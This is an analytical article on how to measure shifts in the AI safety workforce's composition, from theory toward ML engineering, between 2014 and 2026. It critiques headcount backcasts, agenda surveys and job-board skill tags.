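# Measuring the changing composition of the AI safety workforce over time

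## What workforce composition means and how a shift would show

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including systems more capable than any now in use. People do this work at AI companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes, and they come from fields as different as mathematical logic, software engineering and law. The composition of this workforce is the share of its people in each research area or with each kind of skill. A research area, which some sources call an agenda, is a line of work with its own problems and methods. Composition matters to people deciding what to study and to funders and training programmes deciding whom to support.

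A widely repeated account holds that the composition of the AI safety workforce has turned over in about a decade. According to this account, the field needed mathematicians and philosophers in 2014, but by 2026 it needed people who can do machine-learning (ML) engineering, which means building and running the code that trains, modifies and tests models. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a data project from mid-2026, opens with a version of this story and calls it "too tidy", but then treats the move from philosophy to empirical work as something people in the field already partly knew about. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, tells much the same story but presents the change as a loss. His *What just happened?* describes a "partial paradigm shift" towards pragmatic and empirical work, beginning around the time of OpenAI's founding.

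Both authors describe what people work on. The claim about 2014 and 2026 concerns the skills employers look for, and evidence about one can easily be mistaken for evidence about the other.

### What people did in 2014 and in 2026

The clearest record of the early workforce comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its researchers worked on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and decisions are, mostly without experiments on models. In *A Guide to MIRI’s Research*, a page that MIRI has only lightly updated since 2015, Nate Soares tells newcomers to begin with set theory, computability, logic and probability before moving on to open problems. One such problem concerns an agent that is a deterministic program running inside a larger program that represents the world. To choose well, the agent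 should work out what would happen if it took each of its available actions. But it will only ever output one of them, so it is unclear what it means to ask what would happen if it took the others. Soares describes research of this kind as "much more like pure mathematics than software engineering". The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* says MIRI started there because designing an aligned system has theoretical prerequisites beyond those for designing a misaligned one.

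The philosophy in "mathematics and philosophy" was partly logic and partly what *A genealogy of AI safety* calls macrostrategy, which is reasoning about global risks and humanity's distant future. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford did this second kind of work. In 2014, logicians and macrostrategists both worried about advanced AI, but their jobs required different training.

By 2026 a typical safety researcher works on real models. Interpretability researchers study what the components of a trained network compute, and evaluations teams build tests for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs a fellowship that pairs newcomers with mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Interviewees said that some staff at the leading AI companies also turn safety ideas into production systems, where a change that reduces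 harmful outputs must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. They also described AI agents that implement whole features on their own. "ML engineering" in 2026 therefore already includes a good deal of directing AI agents and checking their code, so job adverts five years apart could use the same words for rather different jobs.

MIRI predicted a different kind of shift to engineering in *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (November 2013). Its model was causation, which philosophers argued about for centuries before Judea Pearl and others turned part of the question into mathematics in the 1990s. Engineers then wrote software that used the mathematics. In that pattern, engineers start work after theorists have produced something they can use. The engineers in the later claim work on large neural networks, which people built without waiting for a theory of agency.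 A rise in their numbers therefore doesn't show that anyone solved the problems of 2014.

### Workers, work, skills and demand

A sentence such as "AI safety is mostly engineering now" could be about who works in the field, what they work on, what skills they have, or what skills employers want. Suppose a logician at a theory institute moves to an interpretability team at an AI company. The list of people in the field stays the same, but the logician's work changes at once from agent foundations to interpretability. The logician keeps the old skills and gains new ones over the months it takes to get comfortable with model code. The company may have wanted different skills, perhaps advertising for a software engineer and hiring a bright mathematician when it found nobody suitable. A headcount by research area would show one fewer person in theory, although the workforce would have as many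 trained logicians as before.

Skill demand means what employers, funders and mentors want from the people they take on, not what the present workforce can do. In *AI safety needs great engineers* (2021), Andy Jones of the AI company Anthropic wrote that a shortage of engineers was limiting its safety work. This describes unmet demand, which is the kind employers tend to complain about. If a laboratory fills fifty engineering posts in a month and spends a year looking for one chief of staff, a survey about difficult hires will pick up the chief of staff post. *Survey results* (2025), from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, covers which profiles safety organisations struggle to find. The answers are better evidence of scarcity than of how many people of each kind the field hires.

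### Stock and flow

A stock is everyone working in the field at a given date. A flow is the people organisations hire, admit or fund during a period. The two can show opposite trends for years, because each year's newcomers join a much larger group who arrived under earlier conditions.

Suppose a field has 80 theorists and 20 engineers, hires 20 people a year, and loses nobody. Employers then shift toward engineers, who make up 16 of every 20 hires from this year on. Theorists immediately drop to 20% of new hires (the flow), but their share of the whole workforce (the stock) falls only from 80% to 70% in the first year, or 84 people out of 120. The two groups are equal in size after five years, at 100 each.

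The general rule is short. Let *s* be the theorists' share of the stock, *f* their share of new hires, *N* the size of the field and *H* the number hired. Then, if nobody leaves,

new share = *s* + (*H* / (*N* + *H*)) × (*f* − *s*).

Each year, the composition of the stock moves towards that of the flow by a fraction of the gap between them. That fraction depends on how large the intake is compared with the field, and in the first year of the example it is one sixth. If the field had hired 100 people that year in the same proportions, the fraction would have been one half and the theorists' share would have dropped to 50% within twelve months. The lag is therefore shorter in a field that doubles every year or two than in one that grows slowly.

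Two accurate sources can therefore date the same shift differently. For example, job adverts might show it several years before a headcount does. A source that records only arrivals will also miss the effects of departures and retraining. If theorists leave faster than engineers, the stock shifts sooner than the rule predicts. If theorists learn to train models, the workforce's skills change without any hiring.

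### A share can fall while a number rises

In another invented example, a field grows over some years from 20 people, 15 of them theorists, to 600 people, 60 of them theorists.

| | Early | Late | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorists | 15 | 60 | 4 times as many |
| Everyone else | 5 | 540 | 108 times as many |
| Total | 20 | 600 | 30 times as many |
| Theorists' share | 75% | 10% | down 65 percentage points |

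In this example, theory's share of the workforce fell sharply while the number of theorists was at its highest, because other kinds of work grew faster. This could happen without anyone leaving theory or losing a job in it.

The same fall in share could also reflect a real decline in the number of theorists. If the field had grown to 100 people while the theorists had dwindled from 15 to 10, their share would also have fallen from 75% to 10%. A student choosing between a logic course and a programming course would want to know which had happened, but can't learn this from the percentages alone. To distinguish growth elsewhere from people switching areas, researchers need counts as well as shares, and preferably records of individual moves.

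Shares also have to add up to 100% when each person is counted in only one category, so a surge in policy hiring can lower the engineers' share even in a year when laboratories hire more engineers than ever.

### Why a research area is a poor stand-in for a skill

Most of the available data classify people, papers or grants by subject. Inferring skills from these data requires assuming that each subject calls for a characteristic skill, which is often untrue.

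A headcount by research area can hide differences in training. In interpretability, for example, a researcher might suspect that a network represents some concept as a direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. Stating that idea precisely, and seeing what would count against it, takes linear algebra. Testing it takes code that records the network's internal activity, removes the direction and checks whether the behaviour changes. A mathematics PhD and a software engineer can work on the same project, and a headcount will list both under "interpretability". 80,000 Hours' career guide *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* divides the field by method more than by subject, with abstract mathematics suited to some safety questions and coding experiments to others.

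Governance work may need engineers too, though many counts class it as non-technical. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) defines a subfield as technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. A recent example, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), sorts hardware mechanisms for checking compliance with regulations or treaties by how feasible they are. Writing such a paper requires knowing how chips work, and a count of people in governance would not show that expertise.

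The assumption holds best for agent foundations, because the area is largely defined by its mathematical method. A note that MIRI added to Soares's guide in 2019 still relayed the advice to learn enough mathematics to understand all fixed-point theorems. A fall in the agent-foundations share is therefore fair evidence about where one kind of mathematician works, but much weaker evidence about mathematicians in general, who may have gone into interpretability or learning theory.

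Labels also change over time. A category such as "safety of large language models" would have been empty in 2014, whatever skills people had. Old names also disappear while the work continues. *A genealogy of AI safety* records no new event under "reward modelling" after 2017, yet the technique continued under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its further training. Such a change in how a source labels its entries is a category break, and figures from before and after it are not comparable.

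### Where the field ends

Calculating a group's share of the AI safety workforce requires a count of the whole workforce, but there is no agreed boundary between AI safety and related fields. The choice of boundary can affect the measured share more than any real change in the field.

Suppose 100 people work at organisations that describe themselves as doing AI safety, and 30 are theorists, 50 are engineers and 20 are policy staff (the numbers are invented). Adding 200 engineers from AI companies' post-training teams, who shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text, would raise the engineers' share from 50% to 83%. Adding 200 government policy staff instead would lower it to 17%. In both cases the theorists' share would fall from 30% to 10%, even though none of them had changed jobs.

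Post-training staff are the hardest group to place. Ngo argues that the distinction between alignment research and work on making models more capable has lost most of its meaning, and gives the example of WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the web. Some safety-minded researchers joined the project because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest, and WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Whether the people who built it were safety staff depends on whether one goes by their motives, their job titles or the effect of the product. MATS Research instead distinguishes safety research from the production work that applies it, and reports that the companies fill the production jobs largely from engineers they already employ, who may never have called themselves AI safety workers.

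Counting post-training teams as part of the safety workforce also makes the shift over time look larger. These teams, as we now know them, barely existed in 2014, so including them adds almost nobody to the early figure and many engineers to the late one. One can defend this choice of definition on the grounds that these teams now do what safety researchers once only theorised about.

Academics are also hard to count, because many study safety full time in departments without that label. A list of self-described safety organisations omits them but includes the accountants and office managers of the organisations it covers. Counting papers avoids that problem but requires a definition of a safety paper. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-tracking project, notes in *How we define AI safety tools* that the field has no authoritative journal and no standard category in the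 main research repositories. ETO therefore wrote its own definition, had analysts label articles by it, and built a classifier to imitate their judgements. The definition is broad enough to include robustness, explainability and bias, but it excludes research agendas and normative arguments about what AI ethics should contain. Papers on public policy, or that mainly reframe a problem, are less likely to count. The definition would probably exclude an article arguing for utilitarianism over its rivals but include one on making a system follow utilitarian values.

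This definition is reasonable for many purposes, but it would be a poor way to test whether philosophers have left the field, because it tends to leave out the kind of abstract reframing that made up much of their writing around 2014. Studies also differ on whether work on fairness and bias counts as safety research. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which tracks the topics of AI papers, puts fairness under ethics, separate from safety, whereas ETO counts work on undesired bias as safety research.

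### The six kinds of source

Nobody has surveyed the skills of the whole workforce at regular intervals since 2014, but there are six kinds of partial record. For job adverts, Weronika (2026) analysed three years of postings from the 80,000 Hours job board. Staff judgements about which roles to list and how to categorise them probably affect the trends, as 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* acknowledges. For posts and papers, a commenter on *Estimating the current and future number of AI safety researchers* cites a study covering 2017 to 2022, and *Whose Safety?* extends the record to 2025. Headcounts for earlier years are backcasts, which apply a rule to present numbers instead of using records made at the time.

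In the table, supply means the people in the field and what they produce, and demand means what employers, funders or mentors are looking for.

| Source | Stock or flow | Supply or demand | Years covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcounts by research area | Stock | Supply | Counts made in 2022 and 2025; earlier years by backcast |
| Job adverts | Flow | Demand | March 2023 to March 2026 |
| Employers' statements and career guides | Flow, as employers wish it to be | Demand | Scattered dates from about 2015 to 2025 |
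| Training-programme records | Flow | Demand in the tracks offered, supply in the people admitted | Early 2020s onwards |
| Topics of posts and papers | Flow of output | Supply | 2017 to 2025, from separate studies |
| Grants | Flow | Demand, from funders | 2015 to mid-2026 |

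## Headcount estimates by research area

Of the six kinds of source, only headcounts measure how many people work in the field at a given time. Stephen McAleese has made two, both in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half-time count as one. McAleese estimated about 400 FTEs in 2022, of which 300 were technical, and about 1,100 in September 2025, of which 600 were technical. The rest worked on governance, policy and advocacy. So the field more than doubled in three years. Changes in its composition are much harder to learn from these counts, especially before 2022, because the figures for earlier years were estimated retrospectively.

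### How McAleese counts

The later count, McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), lists every organisation McAleese could find that does technical AI safety work, with the year it opened and, for a few, the year it closed. McAleese estimated the number of FTEs at each one after looking at its team page, LinkedIn and recent research, and describes the estimate as "an intuitive guess". McAleese gave each organisation one category, such as interpretability, then added up the FTEs for every year from 2010 to 2025 and fitted a curve.

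The technical list has 70 organisations and 629 FTEs, or 67 and 604 excluding organisations that have closed. An exponential curve fitted best, with growth of 24% a year in organisations and 21% in FTEs. The non-technical list has about 500 FTEs, and a straight line fitted its growth well. McAleese puts non-technical growth at roughly 30% a year, but that can only be an average, because a straight line adds the same number of people every year and so its percentage growth keeps falling.

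The 2022 count used much the same method but gave a range around each guess, whereas the 2025 table gives only single numbers. The technical total for 2022 was 277 FTEs, with a range of 99 to 558. McAleese added up all the lower limits and all the upper limits to get that range, which in effect assumes that every guess was wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel and the range would be narrower. But a loose definition of a safety researcher would push all the guesses up together, so some of the extra width is probably justified.

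In 2022 McAleese did not sort organisations by research area, so the only split common to both counts is technical versus non-technical. The largest row in 2022 was "other", with 80 people, more than a quarter of the technical total. These were independent researchers, students and people on training programmes, whom McAleese found by going through recent authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. The 2025 list has no such row, and it does not include John Wentworth, an independent theorist who was one of the examples in 2022.

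### The areas in 2025

McAleese names miscellaneous technical research, safety of large language models (LLMs) and interpretability as the three largest categories, both by organisations and by FTEs. The table supports this for organisations, but adding up the FTEs in its rows puts evaluations third and LLM safety fourth.

| Category | Active organisations | FTEs | Share of FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
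| Miscellaneous | 15 | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 10 | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 | 17% |
| LLM safety | 14 | 82 | 14% |
| Reinforcement learning safety | 3 | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 5 | 21 | 3% |
| AI control | 2 | 11 | 2% |
| Multi-agent alignment | 2 | 11 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 1% |
| Everything else | 9 | 30 | 5% |

(The rows come to 66 active organisations, one fewer than in the post's text. A commenter noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 FTEs and with 40. McAleese deleted one row and gave the other 30, but probably didn't adjust the number of organisations.)

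McAleese classes nearly a third of the field, 190 FTEs, as "miscellaneous" and describes their work as mostly empirical and not fitting a single area. Of these, 78 are at MATS, Constellation, Apart Research and the London Initiative for AI Safety. These organisations mainly train, house or organise other researchers, so working at one is very weak evidence of whether someone does theoretical or empirical work.

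Giving each organisation a single label causes more trouble. Anthropic's 40 FTEs all count as interpretability, although the company has at least a dozen safety teams, including ones for control, evaluations and the character of its models. If McAleese had filed Anthropic under LLM safety instead, interpretability would drop from 122 to 82 and LLM safety would rise from 82 to 122, with no change in anyone's work.

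Mathematicians are harder to count at the UK's AI Security Institute. All 50 of its technical FTEs are counted under evaluations, but the institute also funds and staffs work on asymptotic guarantees, which uses complexity theory and game theory to prove that a safety procedure would work given enough data and training. Arb Research's annual survey of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), estimates that 5 to 10 FTEs work on that agenda, about as many as McAleese counts in all of agent foundations.

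The figure of 8 for agent foundations is too low, because it covers only three small organisations and leaves out people who work alone. Arb Research names eight people in the area, and three of them (Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Thane Ruthenis) are not at Dovetail Research, the largest of McAleese's three. Still, even if the true number were four times as high, those 32 people would make up only about 5% of the technical field. The conclusion that the share is small is fairly safe, and it is the most useful one in the table for testing the claim about 2014 and 2026. The table is from September 2025, so any figure for 2026 is an extrapolation, and a growth rate for the whole field doesn't show how the mix has changed since.

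### Working backwards to earlier years

McAleese had only the current size of each organisation, so drawing a curve from 2010 required a rule for estimating its size in each earlier year.

The 2025 rule is the simplest possible. Each organisation has its present size in every year since it opened. The 2022 rule let organisations grow in a straight line, and McAleese explains the difference with an organisation that opened in 2015 and has 10 FTEs in 2025. Under the new rule it had 10 FTEs in 2015 as well, whereas under the old one it had 1. For the years in between, the old rule is

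size in year *t* = 1 + (*n* − 1) × (*t* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*),

where *n* is the present size, *a* the opening year and *b* the present year. In 2020, halfway through, the example organisation would have 5.5 FTEs by the old rule and still 10 by the new one.

A commenter who remembered the field in 2015 objected that McAleese's figure of about 50 FTEs for that year was too high, and guessed that the number was at most 30. McAleese agreed and attributed the overestimate to the model's counting rule, which gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010 because it has 30 FTEs in the list and was founded that year.

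Applying both versions of the rule to the 2025 list shows how much the rule matters. The figures below assume that closed organisations reached their listed size in their final year.

| Year | Constant size (2025 rule) | Growing from one (2022 rule) | Estimates by other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | 25 | At most 30 (the commenter) |
| 2017 | 110 | 43 | About 30 (Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, looking back in 2022) |
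| 2020 | 154 | 80 | About 50 (an article in Vox) |

The old rule comes closer to the other estimates in every comparison, though it still looks high for 2017 and 2020. Those estimates are rough too, and the people who made them may have defined the field more narrowly. But differences in definition alone can't easily explain a threefold discrepancy in 2020.

The 2025 list gives Dovetail Research 5 FTEs in every year from 2022, but Alex Altair, who runs it, put the 2024 figure at 2.

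Tables from the time would be a better check than memories. One candidate is *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a 2022 overview that lists organisations' problem areas and team sizes. Such checks are fiddly, though. For Truthful AI, the overview describes about 10 people on one research project, while McAleese lists 3 FTEs for a group of that name in every year since 2016. Ten people who wrote something together may well have done less than three FTEs of work, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

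Holding organization sizes constant also lowers the estimated growth rate, because it raises the early headcounts and leaves the latest one unchanged. In 2022, McAleese assumed that organizations grew over time and estimated growth at 28% a year. Part of the drop to 21% is therefore due to the change in method.

Another commenter noticed that McAleese's estimates of past headcounts kept rising. The 2022 version of the model estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2025 version estimated more than 100. The commenter suggested that each new count includes people whom earlier counts missed, in which case the present count would also be too low, perhaps by 50–100%. McAleese attributed the increase to both a longer list and the new rule. The longer list gives 108 FTEs for 2016 under the new rule and about 34 under the old one. Almost all of the upward revision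 for that year therefore comes from the rule change, so the revision is poor evidence that the 2025 count misses people.

### What the backcast does to the mix

A total that is wrong by a factor of two or three would not matter much here if the shares were right. The 2025 rule gives the following shares.

| Category | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 10 (18%) | 12 (8%) | 8 (1%) |
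| Miscellaneous | 46 (82%) | 80 (52%) | 190 (31%) |
| Reinforcement learning safety | 0 | 29 (19%) | 29 (5%) |
| LLM safety | 0 | 33 (21%) | 82 (14%) |
| Interpretability | 0 | 0 | 122 (20%) |
| Evaluations | 0 | 0 | 100 (17%) |
| Everything else | 0 | 0 | 73 (12%) |
| Total | 56 | 154 | 604 |

Agent foundations falls from 18% to 1%, which fits the usual account of a shift from theoretical to empirical work. However, the 2015 column also places 82% of the field in a category that McAleese describes as mostly empirical, which is nearly the opposite of that account. That 82% consists of Google DeepMind (30 FTEs), the Future of Humanity Institute (10), the company GoodAI (5), and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It includes the institute's philosophers because McAleese had no category for philosophy.

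Two changes to the method substantially raise the estimated share of theorists in 2015. Counting the Future of Humanity Institute with the theorists raises it from 18% to 36%. Also applying the growing rule, which reduces the estimate for Google DeepMind from 30 FTEs to about 11, raises it to 49%. Both choices are defensible, so readers who want a single figure for 2015 have to choose a method.

The estimates also apply later research labels to earlier years. They include 15 people working on LLM safety at OpenAI from 2016 onwards, two years before it released its first GPT model. They show no one working on interpretability until Anthropic opened in 2021.

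These oddities arise because the model assigns every organisation one category and one size for its whole life, so the mix can change only when an organisation opens or closes. If Google DeepMind had moved all of its safety staff from theory to experiments in 2019, the table would look the same. It would also stay the same when the logician from the first section leaves a theory institute for an interpretability team, as long as both employers stay open.

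METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center and became independent in 2023. McAleese classes the centre as theoretical, so the backcast counts 4 theorists there throughout and adds all 31 of METR's evaluators in 2023. This dates the move into evaluations too late, because the work began while METR was still part of the centre.

McAleese did record one change of direction by hand. MIRI gave up most of its technical research for policy and public advocacy, so the technical list shows it closing in 2024 and the non-technical list shows a new MIRI opening that year with 5 FTEs. This is sensible, but it has a large effect on a small category. Agent foundations rises to 18 FTEs in 2023 and then falls to 8, and the removal of MIRI's 10 FTEs accounts for the entire drop. Arb Research lists Demski and Eisenstat, both formerly at MIRI, as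 still active in agent foundations, so some of the recorded decline is people who lost their employer but continued the work.

The backcast for the technical share of the whole field can be compared with a real count, because McAleese counted both groups in 2022.

| | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As counted in 2022 | 277 | 86 | 76% |
| 2022, as backcast from the 2025 lists | 386 | 294 | 57% |
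| As counted in 2025 | 604 | 489 | 55% |

The two counts show the field becoming much less technical in three years, which overstates the change. The 2022 list missed many policy organisations that already existed, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute. Ten of the missing organisations, all open by 2021, account for 107 of the non-technical FTEs in the 2025 list. The backcast shows almost no change, which understates it, because the backcast assumes every organisation was already its 2025 size. It puts 40 people at the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2022, when McAleese counted 10.

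The estimates also depend on which work counts as AI safety. The 2025 list includes 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of advanced AI, because the centre also covers AI ethics and the humanities. The non-technical share probably rose between 2022 and 2025, but by less than the 21-percentage-point difference between the counts.

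### Counting by agenda instead

The *Shallow review* series instead divides the field by research agenda. An agenda can span several organisations, and one organisation can appear under many agendas. This solves the problem with Anthropic, whose researchers are listed under interpretability, control, evaluations and other agendas. Most entries in the three editions (2023, 2024 and 2025) include a guess at the number of FTEs.

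The headcounts are guesses by reviewers who spent about an hour on each entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and about two hours on each in the 2025 edition. The reviewers say they use only public information and are not specialists in almost any of the areas covered. AE Studio, a company in the 2025 edition, pointed out that all three papers listed under its name had invented titles, although the links led to real work, and Arb Research corrected them. Outside specialists checked drafts of the review, so one bad entry doesn't discredit the others, but the difference between "10–50" and "20–70" is weak evidence that one area has more people than another.

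Some agendas have kept roughly the same name from one edition to the next, which makes it tempting to read them as a series.

| Agenda | FTEs, 2024 edition | FTEs, 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | 1,000+ | Over 500 "in some sense" |
| Capability evaluations | 100+ | 100+ |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find failures) | 10–50 | 100+ |
| Sparse coding (splitting a network's activity into readable features) | 10–50 | 50–100 |
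| Causal abstractions | 1–10 | 10–30 |

The largest agenda almost certainly didn't halve that year, as this reading implies, since Arb Research's own estimate is that the field grew by around 20%. The reviewers made a different guess about the size of a group that nobody has counted. The growth in red-teaming and sparse coding is more believable, but part of it could come from the extra hour spent on each entry or the wider search for papers that went with it.

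The estimate for causal abstractions changed because the entry covered one group, Pr(Ai)²R, in 2024 and everyone using the method in 2025. The reviewers made this kind of change throughout. The review's *Methodology* web page describes agendas in the 2025 edition as "less charisma-based and more about solution type". Simplex, a small company that had its own entry in 2024 at 1–10 FTEs, became part of "representation structure and geometry" at 10–50. The main division in 2024 was between understanding models and controlling them. In 2025 it was between black-box work, which deals with what a model does, and white-box work, which looks inside it. Evaluations became a top-level section because there was so much evaluation work, and model specifications and character training got sections for the first time. The reviewers describe the taxonomy as specific to its year and expect to change it again.

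Adding up the guesses within one edition doesn't work well either. The 2025 edition has 14 interpretability agendas, and their ranges sum to between 384 and 934 FTEs, at least three times McAleese's 122. Some of the gap is real, because Arb Research looked for academic work that an organisation list misses, but much of it must be double counting. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind appears under five of the 14 agendas. "Pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" have the same ten names and the same guess of 30–60 FTEs. Since an FTE is a share of someone's time, a careful counter could divide Nanda's time among the five agendas, but that is hard when guessing one agenda at a time.

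The review is still useful for detecting very large differences. The 2025 edition lists eight theory agendas besides agent foundations, for which it gives no guess, and the ranges for those eight sum to between 14 and 73 FTEs. The top of that range is less than a fifth of the low end for interpretability. Only enormous double counting, or hundreds of unnoticed people in agent foundations, could close the gap. A survey by agenda and a list of organisations, which have quite different faults, therefore both show theorists as a small minority by 2025. The two can't be compared for 2015, because the reviews only go back to 2023.

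Their growth estimates are also similar, at 20% a year from Arb Research and 21% from McAleese. The 20% may not be independent of McAleese's figure, because *Methodology* doesn't show how it was calculated and came out a few months after McAleese's post.

### Over 500 people in one agenda

In the 2025 review, Arb Research estimates that iterative alignment has more than 500 FTEs "in some sense". Iterative alignment means improving a model's behaviour by training it on judgements of its output. The estimate stands out because McAleese's figure for all technical safety work worldwide is 604.

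Both estimates can be right because they mostly count different people. The 500 are people on post-training teams at AI companies. McAleese included only teams that work full-time on advancing technical safety or interpretability, and accepted that this leaves out staff who work on safety some of the time. Training a chatbot to follow instructions is alignment work under Arb Research's definition but ordinary product work under McAleese's.

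The headcount depends heavily on what "in some sense" includes. If 500 people each spend a fifth of their time making a model safer and the rest making it more useful, they contribute 100 FTEs of safety work. If everything that makes a model do what its users want counts as safety, they contribute 500. Nobody has published time records that would settle this, and the people doing the work might not agree on how to fill them in.

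Adding 500 post-training staff to McAleese's count of 604 would cut interpretability from 20% of the field to 11% and agent foundations from 1.3% to 0.7%. Close to half the technical workforce would then be post-training staff, and the shift towards ML engineering would look overwhelming. Without them, the evidence for that shift has to come from evaluations, interpretability and LLM safety, where an area label is only a rough guide to people's skills.

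### Safety staff at the AI companies

McAleese's estimates for the big companies look low, even by the narrower definition. They are 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, together 15% of the technical field. One commenter was surprised that the Anthropic and Google DeepMind figures were so small, and another put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese based the estimates partly on published research agendas and papers, and conceded that they could be too low because the companies had been growing so fast.

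This method works better for university groups than for companies. Academics publish most of their work and list their students online, but company staff who build monitoring systems or run pre-release tests may never appear on a paper. The count is therefore most likely to miss company engineers, which biases it against finding the shift that the usual account describes. It also undercounts university staff, though to a lesser extent. McAleese gives 10 FTEs for the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, while a member of the centre put the number of technical staff at about 18.

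Arb Research estimated safety teams as a share of all staff at five companies (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta). The estimates range from under 1% to under 5%. These are upper limits, so they can't replace McAleese's figures, but they allow for much larger ones. OpenAI had about 3,000 employees in 2025, so each percentage point represents about 30 people, twice McAleese's figure for its entire technical safety staff.

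## Skills asked for in job adverts

Counting people by organisation doesn't show what skills they have. Job adverts give better evidence, because employers have to write down what they want from applicants. Most of the published figures come from the 80,000 Hours job board. They begin in March 2023, nine years after the usual account starts, so they can show only the later part of any shift.

### How a vacancy becomes a data point

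The board lists publicly advertised vacancies that its staff consider promising. According to 80,000 Hours, staff regularly check the vacancy pages of a list of organisations and also hear about roles from experts, colleagues and outside submissions. They judge whether each role could help someone work on a pressing problem, or build the skills and contacts to do so later. This usually takes less than a minute for familiar kinds of role at familiar organisations. Staff publish the roles that pass and tag each with one or more skills, such as "research" or "policy".

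An opening can be missing from the 80,000 Hours job board because the employer never advertised it, or because staff didn't find it or decided not to list it. 80,000 Hours expects to miss good roles at new organisations, outside the US and UK, and at larger organisations with too many vacancies to review. The last gap is a problem here because many of the engineers in the usual account work at the big AI companies. The board also lists some jobs mainly because they prepare people for later ones, so not every posting is for safety work.

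The board's listing policy can change too, which would look in the data like a change in what employers want. 80,000 Hours' *Open position* describes listing policy as part of the job of the head of the board.

### Three years of tags

A 2026 analysis covers 3,654 AI safety and security postings from 540 organisations, published between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026. The analyst counted the tags in data supplied by 80,000 Hours.

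| Skill tag | Postings | Share of all postings |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 1,571 | 43% |
| Policy | 890 | 24.4% |
| Software engineering | 758 | 20.7% |
| Operations | 702 | 19.2% |
| Information security | 683 | 18.7% |
| Management | 512 | 14% |
| Outreach | 253 | 6.9% |

(There are also small tags for data, legal and finance, a catch-all "other", and "strategy", which staff introduced partway through the period.)

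The average posting has about 1.6 tags, so the shares add up to well over 100%. The most common pair is research with policy (414 postings, or 11.3%), followed by research with software engineering (362, or 9.9%), software engineering with information security (231, or 6.3%) and research with information security (192, or 5.3%).

Nearly half of the software engineering postings also ask for research, but only 23% of the research postings also ask for software engineering. At least 795 of the research postings, about half, have neither a software engineering tag nor a policy tag. That group probably includes any jobs for mathematicians, along with jobs for economists and for ML researchers whose programming skills the tagger took for granted.

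This analysis pools all three years, so it can't show how demand for each skill changed. The table would look much the same whether software engineering had risen from 10% of postings to 30% or stayed at 20.7% throughout. Two-thirds of the data come from the last 21 months. This share is inferred from the strategy tag, which appeared on 298 postings after 1 June 2024, or 12.2% of all those published from then on, implying a total of about 2,440 for that period. Each posting has a date, so someone with the full dataset could split the figures by year.

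### Differences between employers

The same analysis groups some of the employers by type.

| Employer | Postings | Research | Policy | Software engineering | Information security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | 37.1% | 14.0% | 39.2% | 48.7% |
| Non-profits | 440 | 46.6% | 29.8% | not given | not given |
| Academia | 229 | 85.6% | 22.3% | not given | 19.7% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 54.4% | 39.1% | 33.0% | not given |

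The AI companies here are Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. The most common tag on their postings is information security, which means protecting computer systems and data from attackers. Of their 253 software engineering postings, 129 also have the security tag, so about half of those jobs involve security and may have little to do with training or testing models.

The closest match to ML engineering in the tags is the combination of research and software engineering. Both tags appear on 17.2% of postings at the AI companies and 20.9% at the UK institute, compared with about 10% at non-profits and in academia. By this rough measure, the UK institute, a government body, wanted ML engineers at least as often as the companies did.

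These shares also depend on which postings are counted. Without the 683 security postings, software engineering would fall from 20.7% to 17.7% of the total and research would rise from 43% to 46.4%.

A single large recruiter can also distort a category. The UK institute placed more than half of the 386 postings from public institutions, and only 11.7% of the others listed software engineering. Anthropic placed 253 of the AI company postings, but its tags are much like its competitors'. The overall percentages could therefore change with which employers are hiring, even if every employer kept looking for the same people. More than half of all the postings, many of them from small companies, fall outside the analyst's categories.

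### A change in the market or in the selector

In a March 2025 trend report, 80,000 Hours said its job board listed an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, an increase of 67%. Listings rose throughout 2023, levelled off in 2024 and reached a record in January 2025.

Some of that growth could come from better searching, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. For example, if staff found half of all suitable roles in 2023 and 70% in 2024 (invented percentages), the 63 listings would represent 126 roles a month and the 105 would represent 150. The market would then have grown by only 19%.

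The report's clearest finding about skills is that policy postings increased after mid-2023 and stayed high in 2024. 80,000 Hours chose the adverts, and it notes that the increase coincided with its new ranking of career paths, which put AI governance and policy first. Its selection therefore included more policy jobs at about the time it became keener on policy careers.

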